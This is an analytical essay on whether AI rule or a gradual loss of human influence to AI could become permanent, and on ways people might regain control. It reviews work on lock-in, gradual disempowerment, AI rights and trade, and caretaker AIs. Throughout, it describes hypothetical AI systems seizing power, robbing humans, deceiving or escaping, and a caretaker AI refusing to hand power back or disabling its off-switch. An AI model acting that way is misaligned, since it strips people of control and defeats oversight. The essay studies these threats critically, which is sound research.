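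A large and lasting advantage for defenders could also make control permanent, because whoever held territory at the start could keep it, even in a world of many powers. MacAskill thinks star systems might give defenders this advantage. The distances are enormous, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a defender could surround a system with dust, which would destroy attackers arriving near the speed of light.

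The first settlers might then keep the star systems they reached permanently, and they could leave surprisingly soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. Each probe could carry the information and machinery to start a civilisation. If AI systems launched the first probes, people might still regain control of the Earth centuries later, but they would find the rest of the reachable universe occupied. Most of the universe's long-run value would then depend on the settlers' goals.

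MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, and it falls as the outcome becomes more predictable. Suppose the future is now equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. If by 2100 a well-informed observer could put the odds at 79% to 21%, in either direction, the variance would have fallen by a third. That is a large change for one century, but it would leave the outcome quite open. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction and disempowerment by AI. By his numbers, those two together account for less than a sixth of today's variance. His estimate therefore gives only limited support to the view that AI rule in particular would be permanent.

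### How much the argument claims

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that very stable institutions are feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that they could not change later. Wei Dai objected that feasibility matters less than how much value would be lost, since few people might choose a method of lock-in that wasted 99% of the universe's potential value. This is less reassuring if the rulers mainly want to stay in power than if they want to use the universe well.

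They regard the arguments about storing aims and preventing disruption as solid. They are less sure about aligning AI systems and preventing drift because, although they know of no convincing objection to total stability, they cannot rule out every source of change. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could last that long in complete stagnation. Leaving aside aliens, they think a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years.

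The argument also assumes a single dominant power. Finnveden agreed in the online discussion that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in. But he thought there was still a real chance that they would agree to set up a stable compromise institution, or that each would make itself stable and rely on strong defences. People would benefit from such a settlement only if they were among the powers that made it, or if one of those powers cared about them.

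### AI systems that seize power

The argument is about institutions that people design, and it is less clear how well it applies to a hostile takeover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after AI systems seized power. They say only that if people fail to solve alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world, so that failure would not bring back ordinary human government.

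Much of the argument would still apply if AI systems had taken over. Whatever they wanted, they could copy themselves to many sites, correct errors in their memory and watch everyone. Preventing their aims from drifting would be harder, because a misaligned AI may not understand its own aims. Restarting it would then only restore the same confusion, whereas a designed institution could return to a version that its founders had tested and approved. The AI's copies might also disagree, and if each wanted power for itself, they would be rivals.

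A misaligned AI may not know how to build a successor that shares its aims. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that made it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. Passing on an exact copy of the goal might not help. If an AI wants to maximise the number of paper clips that it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will want to maximise its own output, and the two will compete for steel. Salib expects AI systems of roughly human ability to see this danger before they can solve it, and therefore to prefer not to improve themselves.

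The caution about redesigning themselves that Salib describes in AIs could make AI rule fragile if the rulers needed to become more capable to survive. But a ruler without rivals could wait. It could run faster or make more copies of itself, which might be less risky than redesigning its own mind, and it could spend thousands of years on the alignment problem before attempting riskier changes. Its caution might therefore make its rule more stable.

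People might not regain power even if the AI rulers' aims drifted or other AIs took over. AI rule would be permanent as long as no ruler ever returned power to people.

The chance that people would regain control through a change in the rulers' aims depends on how often those aims change and how likely each change is to favour people. Suppose the aims change once every thousand years, and each change has a 1% chance of leading the rulers to hand back control. Over a million years there would be a thousand changes, and people would almost certainly regain control if they still existed. If the chance per change were one in a million, they would have only about a 0.1% chance over the same period. A change could also produce rulers that wanted people dead. If each change were twice as likely to do that as to free people, people would have at best a one-in-three chance of ever regaining control,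 however long they waited.

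## The case that a gradual loss of influence could not be undone

Subordination might last because a ruler refuses to give power back, but people might also lose power without anyone taking it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could give up their influence through a long series of sensible-looking decisions, and that the loss could become "effectively irreversible". The irreversibility is surprising because nobody in this scenario is trying to stop people from changing their minds. If a town can hand its planning office over to an AI system, it can seemingly also take it back.

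The argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, and even if AI systems don't gain the control that people lose. Chin and colleagues point out that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control simply by disrupting things they rely on.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence governments, markets and cultures partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. They suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has ever existed without it.

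In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders to suppress a crowd that may include their relatives. The authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which, according to the paper, helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later. Culture also depends on people, since a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them.

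Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence did not prevent slavery or genocide. But it has limited how badly regimes could treat people, because those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI systems do the work, protect the rulers and make up most of the audience for culture, that limit disappears. People's formal powers weaken as well. A strike does an employer little harm if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a vote achieves less if AI systems draft laws that neither voters nor politicians understand.

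### A government that no longer needs its taxpayers

Taxation shows how losing some influence could lead to losing more. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on what citizens earn and spend, and 20% from taxes on AI companies. If half the citizens stopped working and spending in protest, the government would lose 40% of its revenue and have to negotiate. Thirty years later, AI does most of the work, and only 10% of revenue comes from citizens. The same protest would then cost the government 5% of its revenue, which it could easily afford.

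The government's spending would change too. It used to gain from good schools and hospitals because healthy, educated workers paid more tax, but it would now gain more from building power stations and data centres. The next generation would get a worse education, compete less well for the remaining jobs, and pay an even smaller share of the taxes. If people then demanded a law to bring back human jobs, it would cut the government's main source of income, and the AI companies could spend heavily on lobbying against it.

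A basic income would keep people out of poverty, but it would not restore their influence. The state would support its citizens instead of being supported by them, and it could threaten to stop. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. People would rely on the state to correct the economy just as the state was losing its own reasons to serve them.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, expects the politics of a basic income to be ugly. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he said that people would compete for shares of a fixed budget. Governments can tolerate disruptive protest today because most people have to go to work. Duvenaud thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, a government would restrict protest to survive.

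He also thinks a long, comfortable period might come first, with luxury apartments and very cheap services. People would come under serious pressure only later, once the AI economy had grown enough to compete with them for land or energy. If he is right, people would have the best chance of reversing course during the comfortable period, when they would have the least reason to try.

The main real-world evidence for the tax loop is "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with plenty of other income can still answer to voters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's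 ability to rebel or refuse to work. AI workers and AI police would weaken that ability too, so the wider argument doesn't depend on the tax loop.

### How reversible steps could add up

A bank that cut its costs by 5% by replacing its loan officers with an AI system could rehire the officers a month later, but its costs would then be higher than its rivals'. It might survive reversing one such step, but if it had taken ten, reversing all of them would raise its costs by about 67%, and it would probably go bankrupt.

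*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves a simple version of this result. Once an AI system is cheaper than a person, after adjusting for risk, a firm that minimises its costs will not go back to the person. The proof assumes that the costs of human workers and the constraints on the firm stay fixed, and that switching costs nothing. As the paper points out, retraining, new regulation or greater risks from AI could therefore bring people back. But regulation requires a government that wants people back in those jobs, and on Kulveit and colleagues' account governments would want this less and less.

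Governments also compete with one another, so a country that keeps people in charge of its army and economy may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries keep people in charge, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least power.

Going back also gets harder with time. A year after the bank makes the change, its old loan officers are still looking for work. After twenty-five years, most of them have retired and nobody has trained to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people may stop training for a job even before AI can do it, because they expect it soon will. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), human ability returns far more slowly than it disappears, though real skills may behave differently.

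Each loss also makes the others harder to reverse. People might need a new law to get their jobs back, but passing it would require political influence, much of which they lost along with their jobs. They could try to persuade one another to prefer human work, but by then AI systems may produce most of what they read and watch. People might have to regain economic, political and cultural influence all at once. In the two-rate model, this means the recovery rate falls year after year.

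### Butler and Forster

The worry is much older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things and that people were already becoming their servants, since so many spent their lives tending them. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and said that if this was impossible, the damage was already done. His argument is close to the modern one because people become too dependent on machines to give them up, even though the machines never rebel.

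E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is about lost ability. People live alone in underground cells, and a global Machine that nobody fully understands any more brings them food, music and conversation. As it starts to fail, they complain and then get used to the faults. When it stops, everyone dies except outcasts living on the surface. The breakdown at least frees those survivors from the Machine, whereas the systems that worry Kulveit and colleagues might keep working very well.

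### The reversibility threshold

If going back gets more expensive every year, there may be a point after which nobody will pay for it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls this the "reversibility threshold". Institutions can still find the resources to rebuild human expertise until they reach it. After that, rebuilding would take so much money for so long, in competition with AI systems that do the same work better, that no institution would choose to do it.

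Suppose a government agency would pay up to $50 million to be able to work without AI. While half its experts are still there, rebuilding the rest of the team costs $30 million, so the agency might do it. Once all the experts have retired and universities have stopped teaching the subject, rebuilding costs $300 million and the agency won't pay. The agency crossed the threshold when the cost passed $50 million, perhaps without anyone noticing.

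On this definition, recovery beyond the threshold is still possible but costs more than people are willing to pay. A disastrous AI failure might make the agency willing to pay $400 million, and it could then rebuild. So the threshold can move in people's favour as well as against them. To show that a loss of influence is permanent, one would also have to show that people will never become willing to pay the higher cost of reversing it.

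Nobody has measured the threshold for any real institution. Sahoo leaves its location as an open research question, but does offer a simple model of how human capacity might decline. If C is people's capacity to challenge and change an AI system's recommendations, then

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α),

where D is the share of decisions people have delegated, δ is the yearly loss from delegation, and α is a further loss in years when people don't use their capacity. Sahoo's main estimates are 8% for δ and 9% for α. With everything delegated and no practice, people lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year and have about 6% left after fifteen years.

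In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 12 with faster rates of loss and 40 to 50 with slower ones. Sahoo chose these rates by loose analogy with research on topics such as outsourcing and forgetting, so the results are not forecasts. The equation also has no term for rebuilding, which means capacity can never rise, so the simulations can't be evidence that lost capacity stays lost.

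Sahoo's historical check, which uses US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, doesn't help much either. It lists this spending in 2007 as both $150 billion and about 86% of the federal budget, but $150 billion was closer to a twentieth of the budget. The reversibility threshold is still a useful concept, but the dates attached to it deserve very little weight.

### How much AI laboratories have delegated

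AI companies have probably delegated more skilled work to AI than most other organisations have, and some publish figures. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

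Both figures come from Anthropic, which notes that it used its own models to rate who was leading the research. People still supervise the work even when AI "leads" it. OpenAI likewise said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" but that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

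These numbers show that delegation can be very fast, but they are little help in judging whether it is reversible. A company might report that AI writes 80% of its code whether its engineers could take over again next week or had forgotten how to program. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures more closely tied to influence, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation has become.

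### Could people still change course?

People could also use AI to protect their influence. An honest assistant could warn a voter that a bill would reduce her influence, draft a better one and help her find allies. Mowshowitz thinks that if developers managed to align a very capable AI, asking it how to prevent gradual disempowerment "could work". He wouldn't want this to be the main plan, because people might first take irreversible steps, such as making extremely capable systems available to everyone.

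Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose better forecasting tools and AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they deny that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would be enough. Companies and ministries would have AIs that served their own interests, and a citizen whose assistant gave her excellent advice might still have nothing to bargain with. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud also doubts that governments would allow citizens to have AI powerful enough to organise effective protest. So aligned AI is a good answer to the worry that people wouldn't notice their loss of influence, at least if they listened to it early, but a weaker answer to the worry that they would notice too late to do anything about it.

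Voters and owners would also keep their legal powers. If people own the AI systems, the profits should go to people, at least for as long as property rights hold. Duvenaud replies that legal power has failed to protect people before. The English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. He expects politicians to promise voters that they will protect human jobs, then find that competition leaves no workable way to do it. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

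The English kings are an imperfect example of gradual decline because they lost much of their power in open conflict, when Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and their successors drove out James II. The aristocracy is a better comparison, but it lost influence to other humans, and according to Duvenaud it ended up only slightly poorer. A similar outcome might be tolerable for human welfare, but humanity would not have recovered control.

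Some critics think the argument exaggerates how much power people have now. Mowshowitz quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks when humans were ever in control and thinks lasting checks and balances are more likely than AI systems uniting against people. Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't require AI systems to unite. He says nobody ever controlled all of society, but institutions that failed people badly enough lost their cooperation and had to change. He also doubts that checks and balances among AI systems would protect people for long, just as checks and balances among people don't protect monkeys.

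In the comments on Kulveit's forum post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one reader asked why modern economies support so many people who neither work nor pay tax. Another answered that workers care about relatives who can't work. This suggests that people could be economically useless and still be safe if those with influence cared about them. That would be less reassuring if hardly any of those with influence were human.

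Coordination could remove the competitive penalty. If every bank went back to human loan officers on the same day, none would lose customers to the others. Kulveit and colleagues agree that limits on AI would need international coordination. But the more wealth a limit sacrifices, the more people stand to gain by evading it, so they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps while people look for something better. Mowshowitz thinks that agreeing to restrict the use of AI would be much harder than agreeing to pause its development, since nations, firms and individuals would all have reasons to cheat. An agreement could also come too late. If the last loan officers had already retired, banks could return to human lending without a competitive penalty but would have no experienced loan officers to hire.

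Societies could therefore keep some human capacity in reserve. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that institutions need a "usable chain of understanding", in which some people can still explain and challenge what the AI does, even if not everyone can do everything unaided. In the model of *The enrichment paradox*, when AI is close to the top of the model's scale, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more human capability than using AI for every task. Sahoo proposes protected budgets for long-term planning and a rule that people must deliberate over certain important decisions themselves. All of this costs money, and anyone who paid for it alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. But keeping a reserve is much cheaper than giving up AI, so countries might find it easier to agree on.

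Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't show that people have lost power permanently, because they may still have the right to decide, a way to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect all of these to weaken, but they don't estimate how quickly or how far, and they think people can still intervene now.

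## The case that human values and institutions could outlast AI rule

The case for recovery from AI rule consists of several separate arguments, which few writers defend as a single thesis. People who accept one often reject another. Humans might keep their property because AI systems need law too, or AI systems might pick up human values from human writing. AI rule might split or decay, or a caretaker AI might hand power back. AI might also spread so slowly that people never lose control. These arguments depend on different facts, so a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

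### Law and property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AI systems will share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares choosing future AI to choosing a country to live in. Someone who has to emigrate wants neighbours who will trade with her and won't rob her, and hardly cares what values they report in surveys. Once AI systems are vastly more capable than people, Hanson thinks the choice will be more like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have little to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. In a rich enough world, their savings would buy a comfortable life.

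Matthew Barnett made a similar comparison in January 2025, in a forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that people could live off land, businesses and shares, much as retirees live off savings, investments and welfare payments. Another participant asked how law could restrain AI systems that were collectively much stronger than people. Barnett answered that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear, because society upholds the laws that protect them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he had argued that legal freedoms would give AI systems less reason to deceive people or escape.

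AI systems have no obvious reason to uphold laws that protect people. Hanson's argument depends on them using the same law among themselves as with people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, explains how this could work even if the AI systems have no sympathy for anyone. Under law, the members of a large group commit to siding with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to break the commitment has to recruit a majority in secret, and each person he approaches has a reason to report him. Even if the majority succeeded, it would set a precedent, and some of its members could be robbed next.

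Suppose many equally powerful AI systems own 95% of the world's wealth and people own the other 5%. If the AI systems seized people's share and divided it equally, each would become about 5% richer. But if the theft gave each more than a 5% chance of later losing everything in the same way, they would be better off leaving people alone. If people owned only 0.1% of the wealth, a 0.1% risk would be enough to deter the theft. So people could be fairly safe even if they were poor and weak, as long as AI systems saw an attack on people as a threat to themselves.

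AI systems might not see the robbing of humans as a threat to themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns that an obvious line between people and AI systems would make a theft easier to organise, because every AI system could guess which side the others would take. It would also weaken the precedent, since robbing people would look like a special case. In the example, the risk of being next would fall to almost nothing, so even a small gain would make the theft worthwhile. The post therefore recommends a wide range of AI systems and human-machine hybrids, all under the same laws. It also assumes that no AI system is stronger than all the others combined, since one that was could take what it wanted without help.

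Ian Turner, replying to Barnett in the same discussion, asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. Human law has done little for chimpanzees, because they were never parties to it. People would start in a better position, since they already own nearly everything and would write the first laws. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract that would give AI systems ownership of their own weights (the numbers that store what a trained model has learned) and of the computing resources they need. It argues that AI systems would benefit partly because the contract would protect them from each other, which explains why they would want a contract but not why they would keep people in it.

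Turner also asked what would happen if AI systems earned more on their capital than people did. Suppose people start with 99% of the wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while the AI systems' grows by 6%. The AI systems would own half of everything after about 485 years and more than 99% after a thousand. People's wealth would still double about every fourteen years. They could buy far more of anything the economy could produce more of, but they would have to bid for things in fixed supply, such as land, against AI systems that owned almost all the wealth.

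*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that superhuman AI could invest people's income for them, which might close the gap in returns. This depends on the AI not sabotaging its clients. The post also acknowledges that, by default, only a small fraction of people would own significant capital. Everyone else would have to rely on welfare payments, which laws protecting property do not guarantee by themselves.

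### Whether people would have anything to trade

People's property is safer under AI rule if they are useful to the AI alive. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to argue that trade could prevent conflict between the two. It begins with a game in which people and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, and each ends up with a third of what it would have had if neither had attacked.

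A peace treaty wouldn't stop the two sides from attacking each other, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which would make small trades possible. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Peace is then the best choice for a side that expects the other to choose peace too, but a side that expects an attack should still attack.

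The model ignores discounting, which gives later gains less weight than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Their payoffs are only illustrative, so this doesn't refute their argument, but it does mean that the argument depends on AI systems being patient. An AI that expects its owner to replace it next year has little reason to be.

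Trade also requires people to have something to sell, but Salib and Goldstein point out that people don't have to be better than AI at anything. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. Similarly, an AI whose main goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling robots to do so would use computing power that could go toward finding primes.

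This works only if the AI is limited by a resource that people use little of. An AI short of advanced chips could gain by hiring people, since they don't need those chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take it all and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips instead. That may happen, but it is risky to depend on it.

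Even if both sides still did better from peace than from war, the terms of peace could get worse for people. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI could expect about 94% from fighting, so it would accept no settlement that left people with more than about 6%. People would keep some property but have much less bargaining power.

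Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also give a counterexample, the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of Jewish merchants even though this damaged the country's trade. Being useful to the economy doesn't protect a group if those with power over it want something else more.

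The legal proposals could also have conflicting effects. To keep humans safe, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to reproduce, to improve themselves or to full privacy. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could grant AI systems rights and still let people shut down dangerous ones, much as courts already balance one person's rights against another's. Such rules might help people keep control early on, but they also treat people and AI systems as separate legal classes, and that kind of division could later leave people without the law's protection.

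Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives they describe would fail for an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by going to war and gain almost nothing from trade. Their argument is therefore more useful for preventing AI rule than for ending it. If people were already living under AI rule, the legal status of foreigners today would be a better guide to what they might keep. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign residents and companies often have secure contracts and property without the right to vote, because a state that taxed them into ruin would lose the benefits of their business. People under AI rule would be in a similar position, safe from ruinous taxes only as long as their rulers gained from having them.

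### Values learned from human writing

AI systems learn from human writing, so they might take on some human values. If they did, they might later choose to treat people well, or even to restore human government, even if no law or bargain required it. This idea is common in conversation, but careful defences of it are hard to find. Salib and Goldstein mention a narrow version, which they call speculative, in which AI systems trained on human text might come to prefer, for its own sake, that humans perform certain tasks, as people do.

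Even if AIs cared only a little about people, people could benefit greatly. Suppose an AI civilisation produced a million times as much as the world economy does now and spent one part in 10,000 on people. They would receive a hundred times today's world output. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, another reply to Hanson, similarly compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of a world economy devoted above all to pleasing you. People with no property and nothing to sell would get nothing from trade, but they could still benefit from AI systems that cared about them.

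For this to lead to recovery, training would have to give AI systems values and not only knowledge of values. A system that has read thousands of novels can predict what a kind or cruel person would do without being either. The values would also have to survive later training and any changes the systems made to themselves. Experiments could partly answer whether AI goals last that long.

The AI would also have to learn the right values. Human writing contains many arguments for self-government, but also many defences of empire, slavery and the rule of the wise. An AI that learned from all of it might conclude, as many human rulers have about their subjects, that people are better off with a competent ruler. It might then look after people's welfare but never give them control.

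It is also unclear why AI systems with humane values would have taken control away from people. Competition may explain it, because systems that devote a lot of resources to people while competing for power may lose to those that don't. After one system wins, or the rivals reach a settlement, the survivors can be generous without risking their power. But the competition may already have eliminated the systems that would have been generous.

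Perhaps we should not require values under AI rule to match today's exactly. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes Hanson's attempt to treat fear of AI as part of a more general fear of the future and of changing values. If people's values would have drifted even without AI, it is fairer to compare AI systems' values with those of our distant descendants than with our own. But this argument mostly concerns the value of the long-run future. People living under AI rule would still lack control, even if their rulers' values were no stranger than their great-grandchildren's would have been.

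### Whether AI rule would divide or decay

Hanson also doubts that AI rule would last. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and enforce them forever, or many powers might compete until the values best at spreading become the most common. Hanson thinks MacAskill conflates the two and gives too little support for the takeover scenario.

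Hanson's main objection is that immortality is not enough for either a takeover or stable values. Immortals could still compete with each other. Biologists long believed that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Cities, nations and firms have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it stops working well as the systems around it change. Hanson thinks only a single AI that very quickly outgrew everyone else could do what MacAskill fears, and he considers this unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

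This is a good reply to arguments from immortality alone. It is weaker against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who also rely on error correction, restarts from earlier versions, and constant checks by supervising copies. A commenter on Hanson's review objected that firms do age, because their founders leave and their secrets get lost. If so, firms are a poor guide to an institution that stores its founders' minds. Software decays partly because the world around it changes, and a world government might be able to prevent that change. Hanson's point about competition is stronger, because if several AI powers survive, any that restarts from an old version risks falling behind.

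In the EA Forum thread *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist gave a different reason to expect decay. Natural selection continues as long as people reproduce, so any trait that helps them resist or evade a regime may spread. A regime that harms its subjects is then in an arms race with them. On this view, a regime with fixed values becomes brittle, and its subjects will eventually find a weakness. A regime that can change its values may keep up, but then its aims are not permanent.

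This dilemma conflates aims with methods. A chess program can change its play for every opponent while always trying to win. An AI ruler could likewise keep changing its surveillance and police tactics while holding to one aim, such as staying in power. The dilemma works only if any system clever enough to keep changing its methods must also change its aims. The psychologist thinks so, and doubts that any AI able to re-engineer itself could keep the same values for thousands of years, but offers this as an intuition rather than an argument.

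Selection may also work against the subjects, because docile people will have more children if a regime punishes rebels. Suppose rebels have 1% fewer children than docile people, and children always take after their parents. Rebels would then fall from half the population to less than 1% in 500 generations, or about 12,500 years. Other participants in the thread pointed out that a regime could speed this up with genetic engineering or by deciding who was allowed to have children. One compared a regime to animal bodies, which have kept their cells from rebelling for hundreds of millions of years, except in occasional cases of cancer.

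People can invent new ways of resisting much faster than they can evolve them, but AI systems could probably respond faster still. One participant suggested that AI might develop too quickly for people to affect its development, just as other mammals now have little effect on ours. Another asked whether people already run a totalitarian state for farm animals. The psychologist answered that people will eventually learn to make meat without animals, and that an AI that exploited people would likewise find a more efficient substitute. The oppression would then end because the AI no longer had any use for people, so the psychologist concluded that the real danger was extinction.

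Decay would help people only if it left somebody willing or obliged to share power with them. If an AI government split into two hostile halves, one might offer people their own territory in return for help. But people would have to be useful in a fight between AI systems, which is as doubtful as their usefulness in an AI economy. The halves might also make peace, or destroy the farms and power stations people depended on. So a split would raise the chance of change much more than the chance that people regain control.

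### A caretaker that hands power back

People might also hand over control on purpose, for a limited time. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would watch over the world and hold back dangerous technology until people understood it better. The idea is attractive because subordination would be a step towards something safer. Mowshowitz accepts that a planned loss of control could turn out well, but he thinks this would be extremely hard to achieve and that an accidental loss would be much less likely to end well.

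MacAskill's idea of a "long reflection" has a similar purpose. In *What We Owe the Future*, he imagines a period, perhaps of many centuries, in which the world is safe from catastrophe and people work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. In an interview recorded in February (Wiblin 2026), he argued against aiming at any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could lock in errors that nobody can yet see. This is also a reason to limit a caretaker to preventing disasters and to leave the question of how to live to the people it will hand power back to.

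Hanson replies that any power strong enough to organise a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could freeze the world's values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition, and complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. The same objection applies to any caretaker, because stopping every group on Earth from building a dangerous AI would require nearly all the powers that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give to their permanent institution.

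An ordinary contract couldn't make the caretaker keep its promise because, as Salib and Goldstein argue, nobody could sue a party that had taken over the world. The founders could instead make the handover one of the caretaker's own aims. But if they could do this reliably, they would already have solved most of the alignment problem. They could then use AI that obeyed people from the start, and would need a caretaker only if they feared what other people might do.

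They could also keep a way to punish a caretaker that refused to leave. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even an unreliable off-switch, or a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, would make AI systems more careful about attacking people. How reliable the switch must be depends on how much more keeping power is worth to the caretaker than handing it back. Suppose handing it back is worth 100, keeping it is worth 110, and being switched off is worth nothing. A switch with a 10% chance of working is then enough to make the caretaker leave. If keeping power is worth 1,000, the switch has to work more than 90% of the time. The caretaker would also have centuries to find and disable the switch, and people who held one would never have been fully subordinate.

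Somebody must also decide when the danger is over. If the caretaker decides, it can always point to another danger, perhaps sincerely. Suppose that each year it has a 0.5% chance of declaring the world safe and a 0.5% chance of abandoning its mandate for good. It would take a century on average for one of these to happen, and people would get control back only half the time. A fixed date would take the decision away from the caretaker, but the date might arrive during a real emergency. A vote would avoid both problems if the caretaker had to obey the result, but that would mean people had kept the most important part of their control.

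### A transition slow enough to correct

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect none of this to be necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. New AI methods may appear quickly, but turning them into products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. They expect people to remain in control during this time and want governments to invest in resilience, so that society can absorb accidents and misuse and correct its mistakes.

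Narayanan and Kapoor deny that long subordination would happen, so their argument doesn't explain how people would recover from it. If they are right, people might suffer many local failures, such as a hospital that relies on a bad diagnostic system or a bank that can't explain its loan decisions, but would still have the institutions and the authority to fix them.

The argument holds only if the transition is slow and people notice what they are losing and are able and willing to stop. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could take decades without giving people a clear moment to object. The speed of the transition is also uncertain. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude very quickly, but a hospital or a court may take much longer to change.

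### Which of these would restore control

A caretaker that kept its promise would return control to people. A slow and correctable transition would leave people in control throughout, so they would have nothing to recover. The argument from law and property concerns welfare rather than control, and it applies mainly to people who own something. Barnett's retirees may live very well, but others would govern their country, and as the retirees' share of its wealth shrank, they would find it steadily harder to buy influence over how it is run.

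AI systems that learned their values from human writing might restore only people's welfare, or they might also return power to them. Systems that wanted people to be happy would restore their welfare, but only those that also thought people should govern themselves would have a reason to give up power. If AI rule collapsed or split, neither welfare nor self-government would be guaranteed. People could have a chance to take back control, but they might have to do so during a war between machines, with less food and safety than they had under AI rule.

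## Whether a future run by AI would lose most of its value

Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future may not mind who governs it. For that person, a bad transition is a disaster only if AI rulers would create much less value than people would have. MacAskill makes this point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so calling the takeover bad in the long run means judging that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

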